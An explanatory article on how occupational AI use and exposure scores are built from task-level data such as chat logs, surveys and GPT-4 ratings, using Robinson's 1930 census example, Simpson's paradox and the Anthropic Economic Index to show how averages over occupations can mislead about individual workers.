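# From task-level AI use to occupational averages: ecological inference and the differences within occupations

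## What does an occupation's AI use score measure?

An occupation's AI use score is a number, usually a percentage, that measures how much the occupation's work involves artificial intelligence, or could involve it. Researchers publish these scores for hundreds of occupations at a time, and economists compare them with data on pay, hiring and unemployment. Each data point behind a score usually describes one conversation with a chatbot, one judgement about whether AI could speed up a task, or one worker's answer to a survey. Researchers average these data to produce a score for the whole occupation. Interpreting the score requires knowing which kind of data went into it, and which differences between tasks and between workers the averaging removed.

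### Occupations and tasks

US government statistical agencies classify workers by the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). Its 2018 version has 23 major groups, 98 minor groups, 459 broad occupations and 867 detailed occupations, each with a six-digit code that shows its place in the hierarchy. In the code for animal scientists, 19-1011, the first two digits indicate the major group (life, physical and social science occupations), the third the minor group (life scientists), the fourth and fifth the broad occupation (agricultural and food scientists), and the last the detailed occupation.

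The classification groups jobs that are similar but not identical. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* defines a job as the set of activities that one person performs, which varies with the size and organisation of the workplace and is often unique to that person. An occupation is a group of jobs whose holders all perform certain defining tasks. A staff nurse in a coronary care unit therefore has the same code, registered nurse (29-1141), as staff nurses in quite different units. Some official definitions also include a "may" statement, which lists duties that people in the occupation may perform but don't have to.

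SOC definitions are short, so researchers who need more detail use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET splits some SOC occupations further and has data on 923 occupations. Its basic unit is the task statement, such as "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies". The current release of O*NET's *Task Statements* has 18,838 statements, each belonging to exactly one occupation. O*NET uses ratings of relevance and importance to separate an occupation's core tasks from its supplemental ones.

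O*NET groups tasks into three broader levels. The 2,087 detailed work activities in its *DWA Reference* each cover several task statements, often from different occupations. These detailed activities fall under 332 intermediate work activities, which fall under the general work activities. For example, the detailed activity "Review art or design materials" falls under the intermediate activity "Study details of artistic productions", which falls under the general activity "Getting Information". Many authors call all of these "tasks", so two studies of "task-level" use may be measuring it at very different levels of detail. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses two levels in one study, scoring occupations on ChatGPT use from 41 general work activities and on Claude use from 17,659 tasks.

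Occupational AI use scores rest on the task framework, which treats each occupation as a bundle of tasks. In *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues contrast this framework with the older approach in growth theory, which treats labour as a single input to production. The task framework is useful because a technology can transform one activity and leave the rest of a job unchanged. In an example from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, AI can grade homework but not manage a classroom, so teachers count as less exposed than people who can do their whole job remotely. The bundle is an idealisation, however. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2026), a study of the British civil service, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues point out that standard task lists generally give every job in an occupation the same bundle, although real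 roles differ by seniority, field and employer.

### Exposure, adoption and chat shares

Three different quantities go by the name of "AI use", and one of them involves no use at all.

An exposure score rates how far AI could speed up or perform an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The best-known scores come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate O*NET tasks in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could help complete it at equal quality in half the time or less, 0.5 if that would require additional software, and 0 otherwise.

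An adoption rate is a share of workers. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 14,000 American workers for their occupation. They then showed each worker that occupation's ten most important detailed work activities and asked which of these the worker performed and for which they regularly used generative AI. The answers give the share of workers in an occupation who use AI for their job and, among workers who perform an activity, the share who use AI for it.

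A chat share is a share of conversations. Once someone has sorted a platform's conversations into tasks, the chat share of a task is its portion of the total. Bick and colleagues write the number of conversations about task t as a product:

Cₜ = ωₜ × aₜ × nₜ

Here ωₜ is the task's share of all work in the economy, aₜ is its adoption rate, and nₜ is the number of conversations it takes to help with the task once. Two equally common tasks with the same adoption rate will differ sixfold in chat share if one takes six conversations and the other takes one. A chat log also leaves out people who never use the platform, so it cannot by itself give the proportion of workers who do.

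These quantities can look alike but mean different things. Anthropic's "observed exposure" counts a task only if AI could in theory speed it up and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gives less weight to tasks people do together with Claude than to tasks Claude automates. Computer programmers score 75% on this measure, and 81.2% of them use generative AI at work, according to the survey by Bick and colleagues. The first figure is a discounted share of working time and the second is a share of people, so they are not interchangeable. Adoption can also differ widely from what exposure predicts. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a short account of the same survey, reports that medical secretaries and administrative assistants adopt AI at a rate of 16.8%, against a predicted 61%, while laundry and dry-cleaning workers adopt it at 49%, about twice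 the predicted rate.

### The weighted average

Whatever the task score measures, the step to an occupation is nearly always the same. Write xₜ for the score of task t and wₜ for its weight in the occupation, with weights that add up to 1. The occupation's score is

S = Σₜ wₜxₜ

If a clerk spends half the week on letters (exposure 1), 30% on accounts (0.5) and 20% with visitors (0), the occupation's score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, use weights of this kind, estimated from O*NET's survey answers on how often people do each task. They stress that the result is an index of where AI is applicable, not the share of an occupation that it will automate. Other studies weight every task equally. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) does this for detailed occupations, and for one analysis it then averages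 the occupations into major groups, again with equal weights.

If xₜ is an adoption rate, S can naturally be read as the share of an occupation's work that people do with AI. An exact calculation of that share would combine each worker's division of time with that worker's use of AI, then average over workers. The formula instead combines the average division of time with the average rate of use. The two calculations agree only if the people who use AI for a task spend as much of their time on it, on average, as the people who do it without AI.

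Even an exact average leaves out three kinds of difference:

- Tasks within an occupation differ in how much AI people use for them.
- Workers in the occupation differ in which tasks they do. Those in the survey by Bick and colleagues said that they performed, on average, 4.7 of the ten activities on their occupation's list.
- Workers who do the same task differ in whether they use AI for it. Not one detailed activity in that survey had an adoption rate above 70%.

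### Ten workers, ten tasks

Suppose ten people in an office have the same job title and the same ten tasks, and each spends a tenth of the week on each task. There are then 100 worker-task pairs. If workers use AI in 40 of them, the occupation's score is 40%, but those 40 pairs can be distributed across workers and tasks in very different ways.

| Pattern of use | Score | Workers who use AI at all | Share of own tasks done with AI | Adoption rate of each task |
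|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses AI for the same four tasks | 40% | 100% | 40% for every worker | 100% for four tasks, 0% for six |
| Everyone uses AI for a different four | 40% | 100% | 40% for every worker | 40% for all ten |
| Four workers use AI for everything, six for nothing | 40% | 40% | 100% for four workers, 0% for six | 40% for all ten |

Suppose ten workers all have the same ten tasks. Every task has a 40% adoption rate if four workers use AI for everything, or if each worker uses it for a different four tasks, spread evenly. The share of workers who use AI at all distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't show whether workers use AI for different tasks or the same four. Having both rates helps but is not always enough. If two workers use AI for nine tasks each, two for eight each, and six for one each, every task can still have four users. Both rates are then the same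 as when each worker uses AI for a different four tasks, but four workers account for 34 of the 40 worker-task pairs in which AI is used.

An exposure score would not be 40% in every case either. If AI is useful to four people for each of the ten tasks, it could presumably help their colleagues with the same work, so exposure should be close to 100%. If everyone uses AI for the same four tasks and nobody uses it for the other six, exposure may be no higher than use.

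Bick and colleagues use a simple model to explain how such patterns might arise. A worker adopts AI for a task when the productivity gain exceeds the cost of adoption. That cost has three parts: one specific to the task (such as confidential data), one specific to the worker (skill, beliefs, experience), and one specific to that worker doing that task. If differences between tasks matter most, everyone uses AI for the same four tasks. If differences between workers matter most, a few people use it for everything. If the third part matters most, AI use is scattered across workers and tasks.

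The consequences for the people in the office depend on the pattern. Suppose, crudely, that AI halves the time a task takes, the amount of work stays fixed, and the employer cuts every post it can.

If everyone uses AI for the same four tasks, each worker saves a fifth of the week, so any eight people can do the work of ten. One training course on those four tasks suits everyone, perhaps with more practice on the other six, which will now fill most of the week. Pay would tend to rise or fall across the whole occupation, depending on which four tasks they are. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, a technology can raise wages when it takes over the less expert tasks and demand for specialists grows, and can lower them when it puts expert skills within reach of more people.

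If each of the ten workers uses AI for a different set of four tasks, eight people can again do all the work if each keeps doing the same mix of tasks. But each task now has four people who can do it in half the time. An employer who assigned each task only to those people would need just five workers, so the larger threat to jobs comes from reorganisation. A standard training course would suit these workers poorly because each would already know a different part of it, and they might do better to teach one another. Pay could diverge under the same job title, as one worker hands paperwork to AI and another hands over the judgement that justified a higher salary. All this assumes that the ten do the same work. If they share only an official task list and their actual tasks differ, one worker's methods may be of no use to another, and the tasks will be harder to reassign.

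The office in which four workers use AI for everything is the most unequal. Each of the four can do the work of two, so they and two colleagues can cover the whole load, and four of the six non-users could lose their posts. If all ten learned to use AI, five would be enough. Pay might rise for the four if the employer rewards output. Training should go to the six if inexperience is what holds them back. There is some evidence that inexperience matters. Among workers who used AI for at least one activity, Bick and colleagues found that those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more activities than those who had not, though early adopters may simply be keener on AI. Training would not help workers who are held back by a rule against entering client data into a chatbot. In *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), European workers who used AI were 12.9 percentage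 points more likely than non-users with similar characteristics in the same broad (two-digit) occupation to report that tasks had been displaced, and 10.1 points more likely to report new tasks.

### Up to occupations, down to workers

Research on AI and work relies on two separate inferences. The first is from tasks to occupations. Researchers use records or ratings of single tasks to infer how much AI is, or could be, used in an occupation's work. This inference holds only if the task list describes what people in the occupation do, the weights match how they spend their time, and the recorded use resembles use in the workforce.

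The other inference goes down, from occupations to workers. For example, Anthropic matched its occupation scores to individual respondents in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to compare unemployment among more and less exposed workers. The 30% of workers it describes as having "zero coverage" are those whose occupations score zero; nobody asked them whether they use Claude. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026), which provides occupation scores with a margin of uncertainty, warns that the margin does not cover the further error from differences among workers in the same occupation. Statisticians call the general problem ecological inference. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relationship between group averages also holds between individuals.

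In the office of ten, the 40% average is correct because someone has counted all 100 worker-task pairs. But that average doesn't show how much any one worker uses AI. Each person might use it for four of their ten tasks, or four people might use it for everything while the other six don't use it at all. "A worker in this occupation uses AI for 40% of their tasks" is true of all ten people in the first case and of none in the second.

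## Why can an average for a group mislead about its members?

Researchers usually compare an occupation's AI score with another average, such as pay, to look for a relationship across occupations. Even when every average is exact, that relationship may not hold among individual workers, and it can run in the opposite direction. For example, occupations with more AI use can pay better on average even though workers who use AI earn less than workers who don't.

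### Illiteracy in the 1930 census

The best-known demonstration is a sociology paper, W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used the 1930 US census to measure how illiteracy correlated with race and with foreign birth. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Robinson first calculated individual correlations, which use data on each person, such as whether they are Black or white and whether they can read. He then calculated ecological correlations, which use only group figures, such as the percentages of a state's residents who are Black and who are illiterate. He did this across the 48 states and again across the Census Bureau's nine divisions, which are blocks of neighbouring states such as New England.

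| Correlation of illiteracy with | Among individuals | Across states | Across nine divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

In Robinson's counts of people aged ten and over, 16.3% of Black Americans and 2.7% of white Americans were illiterate. Despite this wide gap, the individual correlation is weak because the great majority of Black people could read and most people who couldn't were white. Treating the group-level correlation of 0.946 as a fact about individuals would wrongly suggest that race almost determined whether a person could read.

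Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the United States (9.9% against 3.1%), yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was unusually literate. In 2011 Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data. The corrected correlation across states is about −0.46, which is still the opposite of the pattern among individuals.

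The idea predates Robinson's paper. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces it back at least to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike. The sociologist Hanan Selvin gave the ecological fallacy its name in 1958. Robinson objected that scores of studies had used correlations between areas to learn about people, only because correlations between people were not available, and had not disclosed the substitution.

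### Why the totals don't fix the cells

Robinson's explanation needs only a table with two rows and two columns. These are his figures for New England, in thousands of people:

| | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | 4 | 240 | 244 |
| Literate | 72 | 6,386 | 6,458 |
| Total | 76 | 6,626 | 6,702 |

The ecological correlation uses only the totals, which show that 1.1% of New Englanders were Black and 3.6% were illiterate. Those two percentages make one of the nine points on the graph. The individual correlation depends on the four cells inside the table, which the totals do not determine. With the same totals, the number of illiterate Black New Englanders could have been anything from zero to 76,000, with the other three cells changing to match. At zero, illiteracy would have been 0% among Black residents and 3.7% among white residents. At 76,000, it would have been 100%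 and 2.5%. The true number was 4,000, or 5.3% of Black residents.

An average over an occupation hides its members in the same way. Adapted to pay and AI, the accounting identity that Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, use for votes reads:

average pay = p × U + (1 − p) × N

Suppose 60% of an occupation's workers use AI and the occupation's average pay is $48.80 an hour. Users could average $48 and non-users $50, or users could average $52 and non-users $44. Both pairs give exactly $48.80. Each occupation provides one equation with two unknowns, the average pay of users and the average pay of non-users, so any method that recovers them from occupational averages has to add assumptions.

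### Robinson's equation

The individual and ecological correlations are nevertheless connected. In the arrangement that Torres (2020), in *Describing the Pearson R distribution of aggregate data*, gives, Robinson's equation is

r = η<sub>X</sub> η<sub>Y</sub> r<sub>E</sub> + √(1 − η<sub>X</sub>²) √(1 − η<sub>Y</sub>²) r<sub>W</sub>

- r is the total correlation between X and Y among all individuals, ignoring groups.
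- r<sub>E</sub> is the ecological correlation, between the groups' averages, with larger groups counting for more.
- r<sub>W</sub> is the within-group correlation, averaged over the groups.
- η<sub>X</sub> measures how strongly X clusters by group. Its square is the share of all the variation in X that lies between the groups' averages. It is 0 if every group has the same average and 1 if everyone in a group has the same value.
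- η<sub>Y</sub> measures the same thing for Y.

The total correlation thus combines the correlation between groups with the correlation within them, in proportions that depend on clustering. Robinson solved the equation for r<sub>E</sub>, which means dividing by η<sub>X</sub>η<sub>Y</sub>. This product is small because literacy varied far more from person to person than from state to state, so dividing by it produces a large number. He also showed that the ecological and individual correlations can be equal only if the correlation within groups is at least as strong as that in the whole population. He thought this practically never happened, since people in the same area tend to resemble each other.

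The equation also accounts for the rise from 0.773 to 0.946. When small areas merge into large ones, the averages vary much less, η<sub>X</sub> and η<sub>Y</sub> fall, and r<sub>E</sub> usually grows. For the same reason, a correlation across the SOC's major groups is likely to be stronger than one across its detailed occupations, even though the workers are the same.

Averaging causes little systematic distortion in a correlation when the groups are random. Torres drew 1,000 samples of 64 pairs of scores and randomly split each sample into groups of four 10,000 times. In every sample, the correlation between group averages, averaged over the splits, was within 0.0017 of the individual correlation. A single random split can still be far off, but the errors aren't heavily biased in one direction. States and occupations are different because people don't end up in them at random.

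### Three occupations

Averages for occupations can show a very different pattern from the one among workers within each occupation. In an invented example, three occupations have 100 workers each, and in each occupation workers who use AI earn $2 an hour less than those who don't.

| Occupation | AI users | Non-users earn | Users earn | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | $30 | $28 | $29.60 |
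| B | 60 | $50 | $48 | $48.80 |
| C | 80 | $60 | $58 | $58.40 |

Each average is a weighted one. In occupation A, for instance, it is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 28 = 29.6.

Suppose an economist knows only the number of users and the average pay in each occupation. From A to B, AI use rises by 40 percentage points and average pay by $19.20. From B to C, use rises by 20 points and average pay by $9.60. Pay rises by 48 cents per point in both cases, so the three occupations lie on a straight line. Extending the line gives average pay of $20 in an occupation with no users and $68 in one where everybody uses AI. The economist concludes that users earn $48 more than non-users, although nobody in the data earns less than $28 or more than $60.

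The $48 has two parts. Non-users earn 50 cents more for each extra percentage point of AI use in their occupation, which adds up to $50 from 0% to 100%. AI users earn $2 less than non-users in the same occupation, which brings the total down to $48. The line therefore reflects almost entirely the differences between occupations, and would rise by $50 instead of $48 if AI made no difference to anyone's pay.

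Suppose another economist has a record for each of the 300 workers but ignores their occupations. The 160 users earn $50.50 on average and the 140 non-users earn $40, a gap of $10.50. If each user earned as much as the non-users in the same occupation, users would average $52.50. So users gain $12.50 from working mostly in the better-paid occupations, but they earn $2 less on average than non-users in the same occupation.

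Only comparing colleagues in the same occupation gives −$2. In Robinson's terms, the correlation between occupational averages (r<sub>E</sub>) is 1, and the correlation within occupations (r<sub>W</sub>) is −1. A quarter of the variation in AI use (η<sub>X</sub> = 0.5) and 99.5% of the variation in pay (η<sub>Y</sub> = 0.997) lie between occupations. The equation then gives a moderate positive correlation across all workers, r = 0.499 − 0.062 = 0.44.

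### Sorting, context and Simpson's paradox

One possible reason non-users earn $30 in occupation A and $60 in occupation C is sorting, in which people with one characteristic collect in groups that differ for other reasons. Occupation C may require a degree and consist mostly of writing and analysis. If so, it would have paid well before chatbots existed, and chatbots would also be well suited to its work. Immigrants who settled in highly literate states are another example.

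The other possibility is a contextual effect, in which the make-up of a group changes what happens to its members. Widespread AI use in occupation C may have brought in more business and raised everyone's earnings, including those of the 20 people who don't use AI.

The standard illustration is George Wallace's segregationist campaign in the 1968 presidential election. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that in North Carolina he did best in counties with large Black populations, even though hardly any Black voters supported him. In a survey of the former Confederate states, 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted said they chose Wallace. His support came from white voters, and it was stronger where more of their neighbours were Black. In neighbouring South Carolina, by contrast, he received fewer votes in counties with more Black residents. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, quoted in a Harvard Medical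 School news article on Robinson's paper, treats the pattern as an effect of racial context on white voters. But white voters in the rural lowlands may also have differed from those in the mountains for other reasons, in which case some of the pattern is due to sorting.

Sorting and context predict different changes in average pay when AI use grows. Suppose AI use in occupation A rises from 20 workers to 60, and each new user takes the $2 loss. If the differences between the occupations come entirely from sorting, average pay falls from $29.60 to $28.80. If they come entirely from context, average pay rises to $48.80. In both cases, a user still earns $2 less than a colleague who doesn't use AI. Complete records on all 300 workers at one date fit either explanation, so individual data alone do not show which one is right.

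Either mechanism can produce Simpson's paradox, in which an association that holds inside every group reverses when the groups are merged. For example, the $2 loss in all three occupations becomes a $10.50 gain among pooled workers. The paradox can arise even when an analyst has data on every individual. The ecological fallacy starts from group averages and doesn't require a reversal. Robinson's correlations for race are positive at both levels, but the ecological correlations are still misleading.

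Researchers who have only occupational data can remove some of the sorting by comparing similar occupations. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) does this for 754 occupations in a study of AI exposure and unpleasant or risky working conditions. More exposed occupations have lower scores for such conditions, with a coefficient of −0.674 across all occupations and −0.350 within SOC major groups. Roughly half of the association therefore reflects differences between broad families of work. The other half is still a difference between occupations, and might shrink, vanish or reverse among workers in the same occupation.

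### Claude use and wages

In the Equitable Growth working paper *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) set out to measure how AI affects wages. They built their measure of exposure from Anthropic's figures for the share of Claude conversations that matched each O*NET task. They weighted these shares by how often people in an occupation perform each task, added them up for each of 708 O*NET occupations, and matched these to 415 occupations in the 2024 Current Population Survey.

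Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns control for job content and for demographic and economic characteristics, and report that a 1% increase in exposure predicts 0.5% higher hourly wages. When they separate two kinds of use, a 1% increase in "automative" use, in which people hand a task over to Claude, is associated with 2.3% lower wages, and a 1% increase in "augmentative" use, in which people work on the task with Claude, with 2.5% higher wages. The signs of these estimates are safer to use than their sizes, which are hard to interpret. Taken literally, the overall estimate would mean that occupations with twice the exposure paid about 41% more, yet Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns describe the overall relationship as minor.

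Every software developer in this analysis has the same exposure, whether or not that developer has ever used Claude. All the variation in measured AI use is therefore between occupations, so η<sub>X</sub> is 1 and the within-group term in Robinson's equation disappears. This leaves r = η<sub>Y</sub>r<sub>E</sub>, the correlation between occupations reduced by differences in pay within them. Surveying thousands of people doesn't change this. Controlling for age or education makes workers in different occupations more comparable, but it still doesn't provide a comparison between users and non-users in the same job. This limit applies to any study that assigns occupation scores to individuals, including Anthropic's comparison of unemployment rates.

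The result supports only the claim that, in 2024, workers in occupations with a larger share of Claude conversations tended to earn more than workers with similar measured characteristics in other occupations. It does not show that people who use Claude earn more than their colleagues, or that someone who starts using it will get a raise. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns go further in places, writing that automative exposure "reduces wages by 2.3%". A strong positive relationship between averages is compatible with a loss for every user, as the three occupations show, and equally compatible with a gain.

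The correlation would be likely even if Claude had no effect on pay, because well-paid occupations tend to involve work that chatbots can help with. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found correlations of 0.27 to 0.54 between the logarithm of occupations' median wages and exposure scores specific to AI. Researchers at Pew found higher earnings in exposed jobs in 2023, using only their own judgement of which activities AI might affect. The design also doesn't establish that the AI use came before the pay, since the wages date from 2024 and Anthropic released the Claude data in March 2025.

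Another problem with the exposure measure is that chatbot users are not a random sample of the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) warns that when exposure comes from a platform's records, differences between its users and other workers can carry over into any outcome linked to socioeconomic status, such as wages. If well-paid people are more likely to use Claude for reasons unrelated to their work, their occupations will look more exposed. An occupation's share of chats also rises with the number of people in it. Postsecondary teachers account for 20% of conversations, but Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns caution against calling every kind of postsecondary teacher 20% exposed. That figure is the sum of the shares for 37 separate O*NET occupations, which range from 0.3% to 1.2%.

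Occupations with a lot of automative AI use generally have a lot of augmentative use too, so the opposite coefficients on the two largely reflect the balance between them. The ten occupations where augmentation exceeds automation by the most, which include software developers and postsecondary teachers, pay $55 an hour on average. Occupations where automation exceeds augmentation pay $33 on average. Collaborating with AI may make people more valuable, or it may equally be that well-paid work is difficult to hand over in a single request. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how individual workers in one occupation use AI and what happens to their pay afterwards.

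### When individual data mislead

Many researchers took Robinson's paper as a reason to trust only individual data. According to *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* (2014), scepticism about group data led to a belief that associations in individual data are inherently closer to the truth. Robinson had not shown this, and a correlation among individuals can be just as misleading when the analysis leaves out circumstances that matter.

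Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting Robinson*, made this case with Robinson's own example. They modelled a person's odds of being illiterate in 1930 from their race, nativity and state, including whether the state had Jim Crow laws segregating its schools. Illiteracy differed greatly between states, and the states' racial and immigrant make-up could not account for the differences. Illiteracy was higher among both Black and white residents of states with segregation laws, and the association was strongest for Black residents. The link between an individual's race and illiteracy became considerably weaker once the model allowed for differences between states.

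Robinson's correlation of 0.203 was correct, but it partly reflected where people lived. Black Americans were more likely than white Americans to live in states where schooling was poor, and worst for Black residents. Reading the correlation as a fact about race alone would overlook the role of the laws, a mistake Subramanian and colleagues call the individualistic fallacy. The figures they needed were in the same census volume, two pages after the ones Robinson used. *Response* (2009), their reply to commentators, adds that one critic repeated the analysis with more individual socio-economic variables and reached the same finding.

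The pooled gap of $10.50 between AI users and non-users is the same kind of number. It comes from individual records and is arithmetically correct, but it mostly reflects where users work. A model with both levels does better. Pay in the three occupations follows the rule

pay = 20 + 50 × (share of the occupation using AI) − 2 (if the worker uses AI)

The rule separates a worker's own use from the occupation's use and reproduces all six wages, but it does not show whether the 50 comes from sorting or from context.

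The reverse error, inferring effects on a group from effects on individuals, is easy to make when studying AI's effects. Imagine 100 freelance translators who each complete ten jobs a month at $100 per job, and clients who will spend a total of $100,000 a month whatever the price. One translator starts using AI, doubles her output and earns nearly twice as much as before. A study of individuals would correctly report a large gain. If all 100 do the same, they complete 2,000 jobs for the same $100,000, the price falls to $50, and everyone earns the same as before.

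### Questions about the occupation itself

Averages are enough to answer some questions. A professional body that wants to buy one AI licence for each current user in occupation B needs to know only that there are 60 users, not who they are. An economist can also use averages to find out whether better-paid occupations use more AI. In the three-occupation example they do, and the slope of 48 cents a point describes the occupations exactly, but it is an error to apply it to individual workers.

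Causal questions are harder to answer, even about an occupation as a whole. Researchers may not need individual records to estimate whether more AI use would raise average pay in occupation A, because they don't need to know which workers gain. But comparing A with occupations B and C is a poor guide, because they may differ from A in many ways besides AI use. Comparing average pay in A before and after a rise in AI use would be more informative, especially alongside averages from similar occupations where use stayed the same.

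## How does a chat log become an occupation's score?

Unlike the economist in the example of the three occupations, researchers who start from chat logs usually don't know how many workers in each occupation use AI. They have the text of people's conversations with a chatbot but no record of the users' jobs, so they infer an occupation from the subject of each conversation. An occupation's score therefore describes conversations that resemble its work, whether or not the users work in that occupation.

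### One conversation in the Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and datasets on how people use Claude. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) described its original method in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* They sorted a million conversations from free and Pro accounts over one week in December 2024. To protect privacy, they had Claude label the conversations and analysed only the totals.

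Suppose an economics professor asks a chatbot for help analysing data for a research paper. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first screens each conversation for whether it possibly involves an occupational task. The professor's conversation passes. So do many that have nothing to do with the user's job, such as a request for help planning their own meals, because dietitians plan meals for a living. About 23% of the conversations left after screening were not for work, and Handa and colleagues kept them.

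Next, Claude matches the conversation to one O*NET task. Handa and colleagues used a list of 19,530 task statements, too many to give to the model at once, so they had Claude arrange them in a tree with 12 broad headings at the top and 474 narrower ones below. For each conversation, Claude chooses a broad heading, then a narrower one, then a single task statement. Letting a conversation count towards up to three tasks gave similar results. The researchers also checked 150 conversations by hand and found the broad heading acceptable for 95.3% of them, the narrower heading for 91.3% and the task statement for 86%.

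Handa and colleagues then drop any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts, which protects users' privacy and reduces statistical noise. If the professor's conversation is one of only 14 that match its task, the task counts as unused.

The last step goes from tasks to occupations. The Index matches conversations to the wording of task statements, and some occupations have identically worded statements. Handa and colleagues divide the conversations that match a shared statement equally among those occupations. If 900 conversations match a statement that appears in three occupations, each occupation receives 300, even if one employs a hundred times as many people as the others. An occupation's chat share is the total number of conversations assigned to its tasks, divided by the number of conversations in the data.

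Computer and mathematical occupations had by far the largest share of conversations, 37.2%. Counting accounts instead of conversations barely changed the pattern across occupational groups, so programmers opening many separate chats do not explain the large share. But the figure does not mean that 37.2% of users worked in computing.

### The classifier doesn't know the user's job

Bick and colleagues use the example of an economics professor to show how a conversation can be assigned to the wrong occupation. O*NET's detailed work activities for economics professors include "Research topics in area of expertise", which covers everything from brainstorming to cleaning data, so the professor's conversation about data belongs there. But a classifier normally has only the text, and it may well assign the conversation to "Analyze data to identify trends, relationships, or patterns", which O*NET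 lists for other occupations but not for economics professors. The conversation then adds to those occupations' scores and leaves the score for economics professors unchanged.

Checking labels by hand does not catch this error, because a person reading the same conversation would probably accept the data analysis label, which describes the conversation well. The 86% accuracy rate measures how well the labels fit the conversations, not how well they fit the users' jobs. Some users don't do the work for a living. Handa and colleagues give the example of a request for a basic omelette recipe, which doesn't indicate culinary expertise.

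A survey shows how much the subject of a conversation can differ from the user's job. For its June 2026 report on the Index, Anthropic asked Claude users about their work and linked about 9,700 responses to usage records. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers may have been unusually willing to answer, but we would also expect this gap if they use Claude mostly for things other than managing. A manager who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula adds to some other occupation's score. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot conclusively identify users' jobs without such a survey.

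### From counts to coverage

An occupation's chat share depends on how many conversations involve its tasks. Anthropic's researchers have also published three measures of how much of an occupation's work appears in the data.

The simplest score is task coverage, the percentage of an occupation's tasks that pass the threshold. Physical therapists had coverage of 25% in the original study. Claude users had asked about research and patient education, which are on the therapists' task list, but not about hands-on treatment.

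Task coverage gives a five-minute task the same weight as one that fills the afternoon, and it ignores whether the AI did the task well. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, therefore introduced effective AI coverage, the percentage of a working day that Claude could perform successfully:

E = Σₜ wₜsₜ

Here wₜ is the share of working time spent on task t, estimated from how long the task takes and how often workers do it. The success rate sₜ is Claude's own assessment of how often it succeeded in the recorded conversations, and tasks that don't appear in the data add nothing. The change matters for some occupations. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appear in the data, but their effective coverage is among the highest of any occupation because one of those tasks, reading and entering data from source documents, fills most of their time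 and Claude does it well. Microbiologists score lower than their task coverage suggests because half of their tasks appear, but not the laboratory research that takes the most time.

Observed exposure, from Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, is meant to indicate which jobs AI is likely to affect. They count a task as covered if it meets two conditions:

- Its exposure rating from Eloundou and colleagues is 0.5 or 1.
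- It has had enough work-related use in recent Economic Index data.

They then give full weight to automated use and half weight to augmentative use. Finally, they average over the occupation's tasks, weighting each by its share of working time. If αₜ is the automated share of a task's use, and cₜ is 1 for a covered task and 0 for any other, the simplest formula that fits this description is

O = Σₜ wₜcₜ[αₜ + ½(1 − αₜ)]

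An invented occupation with four tasks shows how much the measures can differ. In this example, Claude users held a million conversations in total, tasks A and B meet both conditions, and no other occupation shares any of the four tasks.

| Task | Share of working time | Conversations | Success rate | Automated share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 19,800 | 70% | 80% |
| B | 10% | 200 | 60% | 0% |
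| C | 50% | 9 | – | – |
| D | 20% | 0 | – | – |

Task C falls below the threshold, so the occupation has 20,000 conversations and a chat share of 2%. Two of its four tasks appear, so its task coverage is 50%. Its effective coverage is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 20%, and its observed exposure is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 23%. If people held twice as many conversations about task A, the chat share would almost double and the other three figures would stay the same. Once a task passes the threshold, observed exposure depends on how people use Claude for it, not on how many people do.

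The condition on feasibility removes very little, since only 3% of Claude use is for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated 0. The condition on use removes much more, and tasks in computer and mathematical occupations score 94% for what a language model could speed up but 33% for observed exposure. It also gives an occupation a score of zero when too few conversations match its tasks, though people in that occupation may still use AI. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, every occupation with at least 20 respondents had some AI users, and the lowest rate was 5.3%, among animal caretakers.

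Massenkoff and McCrory check their measure against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections. For every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected employment growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 points lower. The exposure ratings alone show no such relationship. This is modest support for the measure, since the relationship is slight and the comparison is with a forecast.

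### AI use in "a quarter of tasks"

In the Index's best-known finding on task coverage, Handa and colleagues reported that about 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% had it in at least three quarters. By January 2026, Appel and colleagues had combined data from successive reports and raised the first figure to 49%.

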